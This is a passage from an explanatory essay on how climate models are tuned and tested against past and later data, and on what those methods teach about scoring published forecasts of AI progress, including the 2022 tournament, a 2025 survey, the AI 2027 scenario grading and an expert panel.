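| Department of Energy, U.S. | Reduced aerosol effects on clouds if they were too strong to fit the observed warming |
| National Center for Atmospheric Research, U.S. | Judged success by whether the warming was "reasonable", without tuning to it explicitly |
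| NASA's Goddard Institute, U.S. | Did not tune to past warming or to sensitivity, but preset the effect of aerosols on clouds in some runs |
| Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace, France | Did not use historical runs in development, but chose one of about 12 finished runs by comparing them with the record |
| Met Office, UK | Kept historical runs out of tuning, but made changes to ensure that the total present-day forcing was positive |

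The Met Office has since changed its rule. At a 2020 workshop, it and other users of its model agreed that the model's simulation of past warming was one of its key errors. The Met Office now plans to run a few historical simulations near the end of development, while it can still change the model in response. Its future models may match the record better, but the match will be weaker evidence for them.

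These differences matter when researchers compare or combine models. A 2016 article in *Science* suggested that developers had calibrated nearly every model precisely to 20th-century climate records. Schmidt replied in his post that the models of the time simulated between 0.25 and 1.17°C of warming over the century, far too wide a range for precise tuning. Still, if researchers give more weight to models with realistic past warming, they will favour centres that tuned to it over centres that didn't, whether or not those models predict better.

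### Can the same data tune a model and support it?

According to the IPCC's 2013 assessment, evaluators can't test a model on the quantities it was tuned to, and closely related quantities provide only weak tests. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) had already said that agreement with a tuned quantity can't build confidence in a model. It added that a model tuned to key observations may still predict better than a similar model that fits them less closely. Both statements can be true because tuning can improve a model even if the resulting match doesn't show how good the model is.

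The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, think that a blanket rule against using data twice is wrong. They use Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if the evidence was more probable under the first. Suppose that M is a family of models with the same equations but different parameter settings, M₁, M₂ and so on. The probability of the observed record E under the whole family is

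P(E | M) = P(E | M₁) × P(M₁ | M) + P(E | M₂) × P(M₂ | M) + …

The probability of the record under a family of models is an average over the family's settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was before anyone looked at the record. Suppose two families each have 16 equally plausible settings. Four settings in the first family reproduce the record, but only one in the second does. Tuning gives each family a perfect match, but the record was four times as probable under the first. Someone who initially thought the two families equally likely should now give the first an 80% chance. We can therefore use the same record both to choose settings and to compare the families.

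Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in published climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used the same temperature records to estimate aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity and to compare the two groups. All of the best-fitting models included natural influences. This is evidence for including those influences, because the models without them could be tuned to the same records and still fitted worse.

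A match with the past gives much less support to a single model tuned to it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many plausible settings would have failed to match the record, which developers rarely report. In the institute's model, changes to a few cloud parameters moved the climate sensitivity between 7°C and less than 3°C. Its developers could therefore also have matched a record with considerably more warming, so its match with the actual record is weak evidence for its equations.

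The philosopher John Worrall defends a version of the strict rule. He argues that data used to build a specific theory within an accepted framework support that theory but not the framework. Where data seem both to build the theory and to support the framework, he says, some of them fix the parameters and the rest provide the support. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data throws away information, and that the formula above uses all the data for both purposes.

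A more serious problem for climate models is old evidence. Steele and Werndl give the example of a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring and some hair at the crime scene, and who can't then count them again as further evidence against her. Climate modellers have known about 20th-century warming throughout their work. If they already trust a set of equations partly because it produces realistic warming, the same warming can't raise their confidence a second time.

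Statisticians have methods that reuse data but correct for it. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, discuss one called the Akaike information criterion. For independent data points, its version for small samples takes the tuned model's average logarithmic score on the data used for tuning and adds a penalty:

penalty = p/n + p(p + 1) / (n(n − p − 1))

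Here p is the number of tuned parameters and n is the number of data points. With 30 data points, the penalty is about 0.12 for three parameters and 0.53 for ten. The penalty offsets the advantage a model gets from being scored on the data it was fitted to. The method assumes that data points are independent, but one year's temperature resembles the next year's. It also needs a count of the tuned parameters, and nobody can count developers' unreported choices to leave something unchanged.

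Steele and Werndl agree with the sceptics about ad hoc tuning, in which developers adjust a model to hide a flaw in its structure. Any improvement in fit then has to outweigh the loss of physical plausibility. The smaller raindrop threshold in GFDL's model is a good example of such tuning.

There is also a practical argument for relaxing the strict rule. LSE's *Principle 9* argues that climate modellers have to reuse historical data because they can't wait 50 years for new observations. They have some shorter tests, on later years and on climates they didn't tune to, but these are useful only if people know what the tuning covered.

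### Declaring the targets

Developers should therefore say which observations they tuned to. Centres that contributed to the models in the IPCC's 2013 assessment didn't have to document their tuning. Schmidt and colleagues recommend that every description of a model list its tuning targets, the quantities that developers only monitored, and any use of historical trends. Hourdin and colleagues also want centres to record where they had to push a parameter to its limits, and to publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. If both versions match the past but predict different futures, readers can see that the match doesn't show which prediction is right.

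A useful declaration also covers less obvious forms of selection, such as versions that developers dropped and parameters they stopped changing because the results looked right. Modellers of AI progress usually know the trend they are fitting, and they can likewise list the curves and starting dates they tried.

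## How do climate scientists test a model on data it was not tuned to?

The cleanest test of a published climate model is to compare its projections with what happens afterward, because nobody could have tuned it to those years. Scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and some can now be checked against decades of later observations. Forecasters of El Niño and other natural climate swings can't rely on waiting because too few events happen. Instead, they run their models from many past dates and try to keep out observations made after each date.

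### Fifty years of projections

Hausfather and colleagues looked for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide levels. They found 14 projections in eleven papers and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports, the last of which came out in 2001, making 17 in total. They scored every projection that met the criteria, which left little room to pick out the successes.

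Most of the early projections came from a few equations for the planet's energy balance. Scientists can't have tuned these equations to a warming trend, because in the early 1970s they thought the world had been cooling for decades.

The researchers compared the rate of warming in each projection with the observed rate, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little.

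They also gave each projection a skill score, with no change in temperature as the reference forecast. The average score was 0.69. The best was 0.93, for a 1981 projection by James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues, and the worst was 0.19, for a 1971 model by Rasool and Schneider that was far too insensitive to carbon dioxide. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, attributes the low sensitivity mainly to two physical effects that the model left out, including the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider identified the problem in 1975 and published a much better projection in 1981.

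### Was the model wrong, or its inputs?

A climate model calculates how much the world warms in response to a forcing, but modellers have to assume future emissions. If they assume wrongly, even a model with perfect physics will project the wrong amount of warming. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing was clearly stronger or weaker than the real one.

Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as an implied transient climate response (implied TCR). The transient climate response is the warming at the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. It is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the ocean is still warming at that point.

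implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT/ΔF is the slope of temperature against human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. If the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre while the temperature rises by 0.5°C, the implied TCR is 1.85°C. The calculation leaves out volcanoes and changes in the sun because temperature doesn't respond fully to a sudden jump in forcing. The researchers estimated the real-world value by combining five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing.

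Three scenarios that Hansen's group published in 1988 show the effect of correcting for forcing. Scenario A assumed fast emissions growth, Scenario B was "perhaps the most plausible", and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts that kept forcing roughly constant after 2000. Scenario B projected 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because the group had overestimated methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

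| Scenario | Forcing, compared with the best estimate | Skill on warming | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grew 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Grew 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, but the average skill score stayed at 0.69 because the correction raised some scores and lowered others. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on warming but 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. His model was too sensitive and the forcing he assumed was too low, so the errors cancelled in the warming projection.

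This kind of evaluation, called a conditional test, checks whether the forecast would have been right if its inputs had been right. One reader of Schmidt's post compared it to judging a doctor who tells patients their cancer risk if they smoke no cigarettes, one pack a day or two packs. The doctor isn't wrong just because a patient goes on to smoke a pack and a half.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied to the same post that the Hansen forecasts "ran hot", but agreed that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict emissions. Someone who used Scenario B in 1988 to plan for the climate of 2017 would have planned for too much warming, whatever the cause. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Users need to know how well a forecaster predicts both the inputs and the physics, so the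 conditional score should accompany the plain one, not replace it.

The conditional test also leaves part of the physics untested. In the approximation used earlier, the implied TCR is 3.7/(λ + u), so here too a large ocean heat uptake u can offset a high climate sensitivity.

### How hard was the test?

Matthew Lilley of the Australian National University, quoted in the blog post *Epstein Audit I*, works out that the skill score on warming amounts to

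1 − |model trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|

An average score of 0.69 by this formula means a typical projection missed the observed trend by about 31%. Any projection between no warming and twice the observed warming gets a positive score. Lilley concludes that the scores mainly show that the models beat a forecast of no increase "by a decent margin".

How much it means to beat a no-change forecast depends on the date. In 1970, no change was harder to beat than the recent trend, which pointed to slight cooling. By the 1990 IPCC report, the world had been warming since the 1970s, so a straight line through recent temperatures would have been harder to beat than no change. Hausfather and colleagues didn't score the models against a trend line.

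Lilley also argues that the confidence intervals for the observations are far too wide, so even models that contradict each other can pass. The published scores partly support this. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counts as consistent on warming per unit of forcing, with a skill score of 0.51, but the interval around that score runs from −0.11 to 0.94, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model is accurate. The rise from ten consistent projections to 14 therefore partly reflects uncertainty about the real forcing, and the skill scores are more informative than the count.

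The economist Ross McKitrick made a longer critique in a January 2020 blog post. He first points out that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world near the start of the period covered by the 1988 and 1990 projections, which makes the later warming look steeper. When he removed the effects of volcanoes and El Niño from one temperature record, the trend since 1988 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, compared with 0.28 in Scenario B.

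If we accept that adjustment, Scenario B warms nearly 50% too much even after we divide its trend by 1.27 to correct the forcing. This result calls for caution because McKitrick's own test found no significant difference between the adjusted and unadjusted trends. He also justifies the adjustment by saying that climate projections don't simulate eruptions, but Scenarios B and C did include them, so he removed volcanic effects from the observations but not from the scenarios.

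His main objection is to the regression behind the implied TCR. By his tests, temperature tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but disturbances to the forcing persist. Regressing one kind of series on the other can produce results that look much more precise than they are. When he instead regressed yearly changes in temperature on yearly changes in forcing, the models still didn't differ significantly from the observations, but the range for the real world's TCR ran from negative values to implausibly high ones. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models this way.

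McKitrick concedes that using yearly changes discards information about slow effects. This loss is serious here because the ocean delays much of the response to forcing. Other researchers also dispute his premise. McKitrick, Vogelsang and Christy (2023), in *Temperature Trends, Climate Attribution and the Nonstationarity Question*, report an argument from the climate econometrics literature that if human-caused forcing dominates the climate, disturbances to temperature must persist too. In that case, the mismatch McKitrick describes would disappear.

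A comment by Nic Lewis, published with McKitrick's post, raises a stronger objection to the earliest models. Several of them counted only carbon dioxide, but total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than carbon dioxide forcing since 1970. A model that got both the carbon dioxide and the warming right must therefore have been more than 50% too sensitive. Hausfather and colleagues agree that several 1970s models were somewhat too sensitive, probably because they ignored ocean heat uptake. The skill score of Manabe's projection falls from 0.84 to 0.51 when they correct for forcing, which is broadly consistent with Lewis's argument. Later projections are better evidence for the physics. The score of the IPCC's 1990 projection, for example, rises from 0.63 to 0.86 after the same correction.

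The correction fails for Scenario C. It assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which is a good approximation if the forcing rises smoothly. In Scenario C the forcing stopped rising in 2000, but the simulated world kept warming as the ocean caught up. Dividing that continued warming by almost no extra forcing gives an implied TCR that is too high, even though Scenarios A and B came from the same model and passed. Hausfather and colleagues report this failure, and Schmidt also says the correction doesn't work well there. A conditional test can correct an input only if we know roughly how the output depends on it.

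### Starting a model from many past dates

Seasonal and decadal forecasts, unlike long-range projections, try to predict when natural swings such as El Niño will occur, so they have to start from the actual state of the ocean and atmosphere. Forecasters call such a run initialised. To make a hindcast, they set the model to the conditions observed on a past date, run it forward for months or years, and repeat this from many other dates.

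In 2011, the founders of the North American Multimodel Ensemble, a group of seasonal forecasting models, set rules for its hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons. Becker, Kirtman and colleagues (2022) describe these rules in *A Decade of the North American Multimodel Ensemble (NMME)*. Each centre had to run hindcasts for 1982 to 2010 with the same model version and starting method as its live forecasts. Otherwise the hindcasts would measure the skill of a different system. Centres also had to supply raw temperatures so that users could make their own corrections.

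Forecasts need correcting because every model drifts. It starts close to the observations, then moves towards its own average climate, which may be warmer or cooler than the real one. Forecasters average the model's hindcasts for each calendar month and each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and subtract that average from each new forecast. Suppose that hindcasts started in January average 28.5°C for July's sea temperature, while real Julys average 27.5°C. If a new January forecast gives 29°C for July, that is 0.5°C above the model's average, so the corrected forecast is 0.5°C above the real average, or 28°C.

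This correction works only if the drift stays the same. *Assessing probabilistic predictions of ENSO phase and intensity* (Tippett, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2017) describes an American model whose first-month forecasts for the tropical Pacific were too cool before 1999 and too warm afterwards, because the data used to start it changed. The researchers calculated separate averages for the two periods, which cut the typical error from 0.43°C to 0.25°C. They acknowledge that this gave the model an advantage over others with only one average. A forecaster in 1999 could not have made this correction, because nobody had the later hindcasts yet.

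Initialised hindcasts also need a suitable reference, because global temperature has risen for decades and a model can forecast it well just by responding to greenhouse gases. To find out what the starting observations add, researchers compare the hindcasts with an uninitialised run of the model, which has the same forcing but doesn't start from observed weather and ocean conditions. If both score equally well, the skill comes from the forcing.

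### Artificial skill

Drift correction is a common source of artificial skill, meaning apparent skill that a real forecast could not attain. A standard precaution is cross-validation, in which forecasters correct each year using drift estimated only from the other years. The World Meteorological Organization has called this best practice.

Risbey and colleagues tested nine models on El Niño forecasts for 1999 onwards, using both a fair correction based on 1982 to 1998 and an unfair one based on the test years. They also cross-validated the unfair correction by leaving out up to seven years around each forecast. This barely changed the results, because the remaining years still reflected how the model behaved in the test period, including in years after the forecast.

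In forecasts six months ahead, four of the models came closer to the observations with the unfair correction than with the fair one about 80% of the time. With the fair correction, one model's forecasts were about 1°C too warm on average, twice the 0.5°C departure from normal that defines an El Niño. The tropical Pacific had cooled slightly between the two periods, but the models had drifted warmer.

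An unfair correction can distort a comparison between models even when every model receives it. Two of the models that ranked among the best with the unfair correction were among the worst with the fair one. With the fair correction, most of the models did no better than a simple regression that predicts future sea temperature from the current value.

Even a fair test can mislead if it covers only one period. The models beat the regression at predicting the onset of El Niño after 1999 because their warm drift happened to shift forecasts in the right direction. When Risbey and colleagues swapped the two periods, the drift reversed and the advantage disappeared. The pattern was the opposite for La Niña.

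### When hindcasts meet the future

The strongest check on a hindcast is the same system's record in real time. Every December, Philip Klotzbach and William Gray of Colorado State University issued a forecast for the following year's Atlantic hurricane season. They used statistical formulas rather than a physical model, and only formulas that had done well on decades of past data. Klotzbach and Gray (2011), in *Qualitative Discussion of Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Activity for 2012*, report what happened to the three schemes they tried.

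| Scheme | Hindcast result | Real-time result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Explained 40% to 58% of the variation in six measures of storm activity, 1950–1990, with cross-validation | No skill, 1992–2001 |
| Second | Correlation of 0.79 with an index of hurricane activity, 1950–2001 | Correlation of 0.13, 2002–2011 |
| Third | Similar to the second, with fewer predictors | No skill, 2008–2011 |

The second scheme's correlation of 0.79 means that it accounted for about 62% of the year-to-year variation in the hindcasts, compared with less than 2% in real time. Ten years is a small sample, but the correlation over all 20 years of December forecasts was 0.04. Klotzbach and Gray stopped including numbers in their December forecasts, though their June and August forecasts had shown real-time skill since 1984.

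They attribute the failure to relationships that broke down. For example, rainfall in West Africa had predicted the next year's major hurricanes well for 41 years, then stopped doing so. The way the predictors were selected probably contributed too. If forecasters choose predictors because they tracked hurricanes from 1950 to 1990, cross-validation can't undo that choice, since the forecasters already used the data from each left-out year to make it.

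Real-time skill can also drop because the period being forecast is harder to predict. Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2012), in *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11*, found that 20 El Niño models had somewhat lower skill in those years than less advanced models had shown in the 1980s and 1990s. Hindcasts for 1981 to 2011 showed that 2002–2011 was harder to predict. Comparing a live score with a hindcast score is therefore fair only if both cover equally difficult years, or if we measure both against a reference forecast that also does worse in hard years.

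Hermanson, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *WMO Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update*, evaluate their decadal forecasting system on hindcasts from 1961 to 2018, and note that few real-time forecasts are old enough to check. They also examine a real-time forecast made in late 2015 for the years 2016 to 2020. It got much of the global pattern right, including a very warm Arctic, but the changes it predicted were often too small. Polar temperatures rose more than forecast, although the hindcasts had shown high skill there.

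The same researchers gave a 90% chance that at least one year from 2021 to 2025 would be warmer than 2016, the record at the time. That happened, but one success is weak evidence about whether 90% was the right probability. The WMO now lists 2024 as the warmest year and gives an 86% chance that a year between 2026 and 2030 will be warmer.

### What other fields can borrow

Forecasters can record the inputs they assume. If a forecast of AI capabilities assumes that computing power triples every year, someone can later check whether the forecast failed because computing power grew more slowly. That check requires knowing how capabilities depend on computing power. Climate scientists get the equivalent relationship from physics, which is how modellers in 1970 could project warming that the temperature record didn't yet show. Forecasters of AI progress mostly have to estimate this relationship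 from past data, as Klotzbach and Gray did with rainfall and hurricanes, and it may stop holding, as theirs did.

Other fields also have fewer dates to start forecasts from than climate science does. Monthly hindcasts from 1982 to 2010 give each seasonal model 348 starting points. SWE-bench Verified has existed only since 2024. Hindcasts of its scores from successive months would overlap almost entirely and add little evidence. There is also no earlier period to swap with the test period in the way Risbey and colleagues did.

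A climate modeller can also start a model from 1982 by loading that year's observations. Later events can still have influenced the tuning, but the model doesn't store a record of them. Nobody can reset a trained language model to an earlier year in this way.

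## How accurate were published forecasts of AI progress?

Archived forecasts are the most reliable evidence of how well people predict AI progress, though it still matters who chose the questions and who scored the forecasts.

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began tracking forecasts of AI benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that by 2023 both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual scores fell in "the far right tail" of their forecasts, meaning they had thought such high scores possible but very unlikely.

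### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Four of them concerned AI milestones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students. The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

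| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These figures need careful interpretation, because even an excellent forecaster sometimes gives a low probability to what happens. Suppose each figure is the chance the group gave to a result at least that good. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the figure would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and would average 50% over many questions. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

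If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000. If all four depended entirely on a single thing, such as how fast language models improved, the chance would be about one in ten. The actual chance is somewhere between, so the superforecasters were probably too cautious about AI. The evidence that the experts were too cautious is weaker, because the same range for them is about one in 25 to one in four.

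The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field.

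Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change method and none that it beat the trend method.

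The institute says that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have been terrible for the MATH benchmark. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about whether people can beat a trend line on AI benchmarks. The 38 questions are also the ones that resolved soonest, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

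### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey asked about a much shorter period, roughly the year 2025. Its 421 respondents were not typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. According to Epoch AI, they came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

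The survey did not set a reference forecast. The last column of this table uses "no change" from the latest figure available to respondents.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.40 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.82 |
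| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.93 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.00 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.69 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | about −61 |

The high skill values on the benchmarks are less impressive than they look because scores were rising quickly. Still, the median forecast was within a point of the outcome on FrontierMath and close on RE-Bench. It was much too low only on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate its trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

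The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because its overall median of 40% combined errors in opposite directions. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Respondents also started from a more generous measurement than the one that settled the question. The starting score came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI, which measured the outcome, got a best score of only 18.7% for o3.

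Other benchmarks changed during the year. OSWorld's maintainers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody had tested two newer rival models. Epoch AI thinks one of those might have scored higher, in which case the forecast of 1.1 was too low. More careful scoring can't fix these problems, because the available results don't measure quite what people forecast.

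The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's corrected figure of $6.4 billion. Even tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

More than a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. That looks like good calibration on benchmarks and overconfidence on revenue. However, all 111 revenue ranges were forecasts of the same outcome, and one surprising year could make almost any group look overconfident.

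The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The score is weak evidence of poor forecasting because it covers only three questions, all about one company's decisions. The forecast for weapons was too low because many respondents doubted that models would give real help to people with only basic scientific training.

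### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In it, AI systems automate coding at a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, in early 2027. They then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives within about a year. The group also built a quantitative model of the timing, but the scenario includes enough dates and figures to compare directly with events.

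Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published a grading in February 2026. They estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The basic idea is a ratio of times:

pace = months the scenario took to make a gain / months reality took to make it

OpenAI's valuation, for example, grew at about 0.33 times the pace in the scenario. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October.

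The AI Futures Project put the overall pace of progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, events the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and happen in about December 2027. Events it places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take 51 months and happen in mid-2029. The group then moved this range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

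The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%, because they consider computing power less informative about AI's abilities. This method made their scenario look less accurate, so they probably didn't choose it to flatter themselves, but they hadn't settled on it in advance.

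The result for coding time horizons depended on which version of the forecast was graded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. At an 80% success rate, progress was 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path from the group's own model.

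Graders can also disagree about the outcomes. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the score rose only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review, reports 80% for the same model and notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer Anthropic model, reached 82% in September. The higher figures probably come from tests in which the models could make several attempts. By those figures, the prediction was close, but progress was slightly slower than predicted.

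The forecast of how much AI speeds up software work at AI companies got the worst grade. After publication, the authors decided they had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start, so there seemed to be almost no progress when measured from that original estimate. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project called the grade "arguably" too harsh, because the speed-up had increased over the year.

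Averages can also hide opposite errors. One of the authors explains in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that a published grade of 80%, which a critic had read as a revenue grade, averaged revenue and valuation. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's prediction of $18 billion, while valuation was behind.

The authors judged most of AI 2027's non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. They admit that some were easy, since a few had already come true when they published. They also got some wrong. For example, they put the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

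The group's second and latest grading came in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and they used 75% in their own forecasts. At 75%, AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers by mid-2027, and at 60% by early 2028. The rise from 65% in the first grading isn't a clean measure of acceleration, because they dropped some older predictions, including the SWE-bench score that the scenario had missed badly. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public issue, though they suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure it.

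In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to take over nearly all human work. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was somewhat later. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outperform the best human coders was 2030, about three years after the scenario's date. A milestone can be delayed for decades but can come only a little early, so the most likely year is often earlier than the median, and a scenario set in that year will more often be too early than too late. A pace of 65% or 75% means that the scenario's dates were too early, but not necessarily that the team's probabilities were wrong.

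### First results from a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts are less self-selected than AI Digest's respondents. The institute reports that 41 of the panel's 76 computer scientists are professors, and 30 of those work at top-20 institutions.

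In late 2025, experts in the LEAP survey forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

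A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model scored 33% by solving five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and the set of problems changes over time. The forecast was still far too low, but ability improved less than the score suggests.

In April and May 2026, the LEAP survey asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the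 survey closed. Most of the increase that the panel expected over about eight months had already happened by then.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares more LEAP forecasts with outcomes. Todd, who is on the panel, also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted, and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

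Todd attributes his errors partly to a bad rule of thumb. After progress sped up in 2024, his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, although on the usual S-shaped curve it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Scoring forecasts before they are due can make them look more skewed towards underestimates than they are. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 is already wrong if the score reaches 94% in September, but a forecast that is too high cannot be proved wrong until 31 December. If a panel makes ten forecasts for the end of the year, five too high and five too low, an examiner in October may find several errors, all of them underestimates.

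Most of the LEAP results so far are of this kind. One that had come due was the share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected 4% and the outcome was 5.7%, which was also an underestimate but a much milder one. The catch doesn't fully explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath, but because of it we can learn little from the proportion of underestimates in these early results.

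### Do the errors point the same way?

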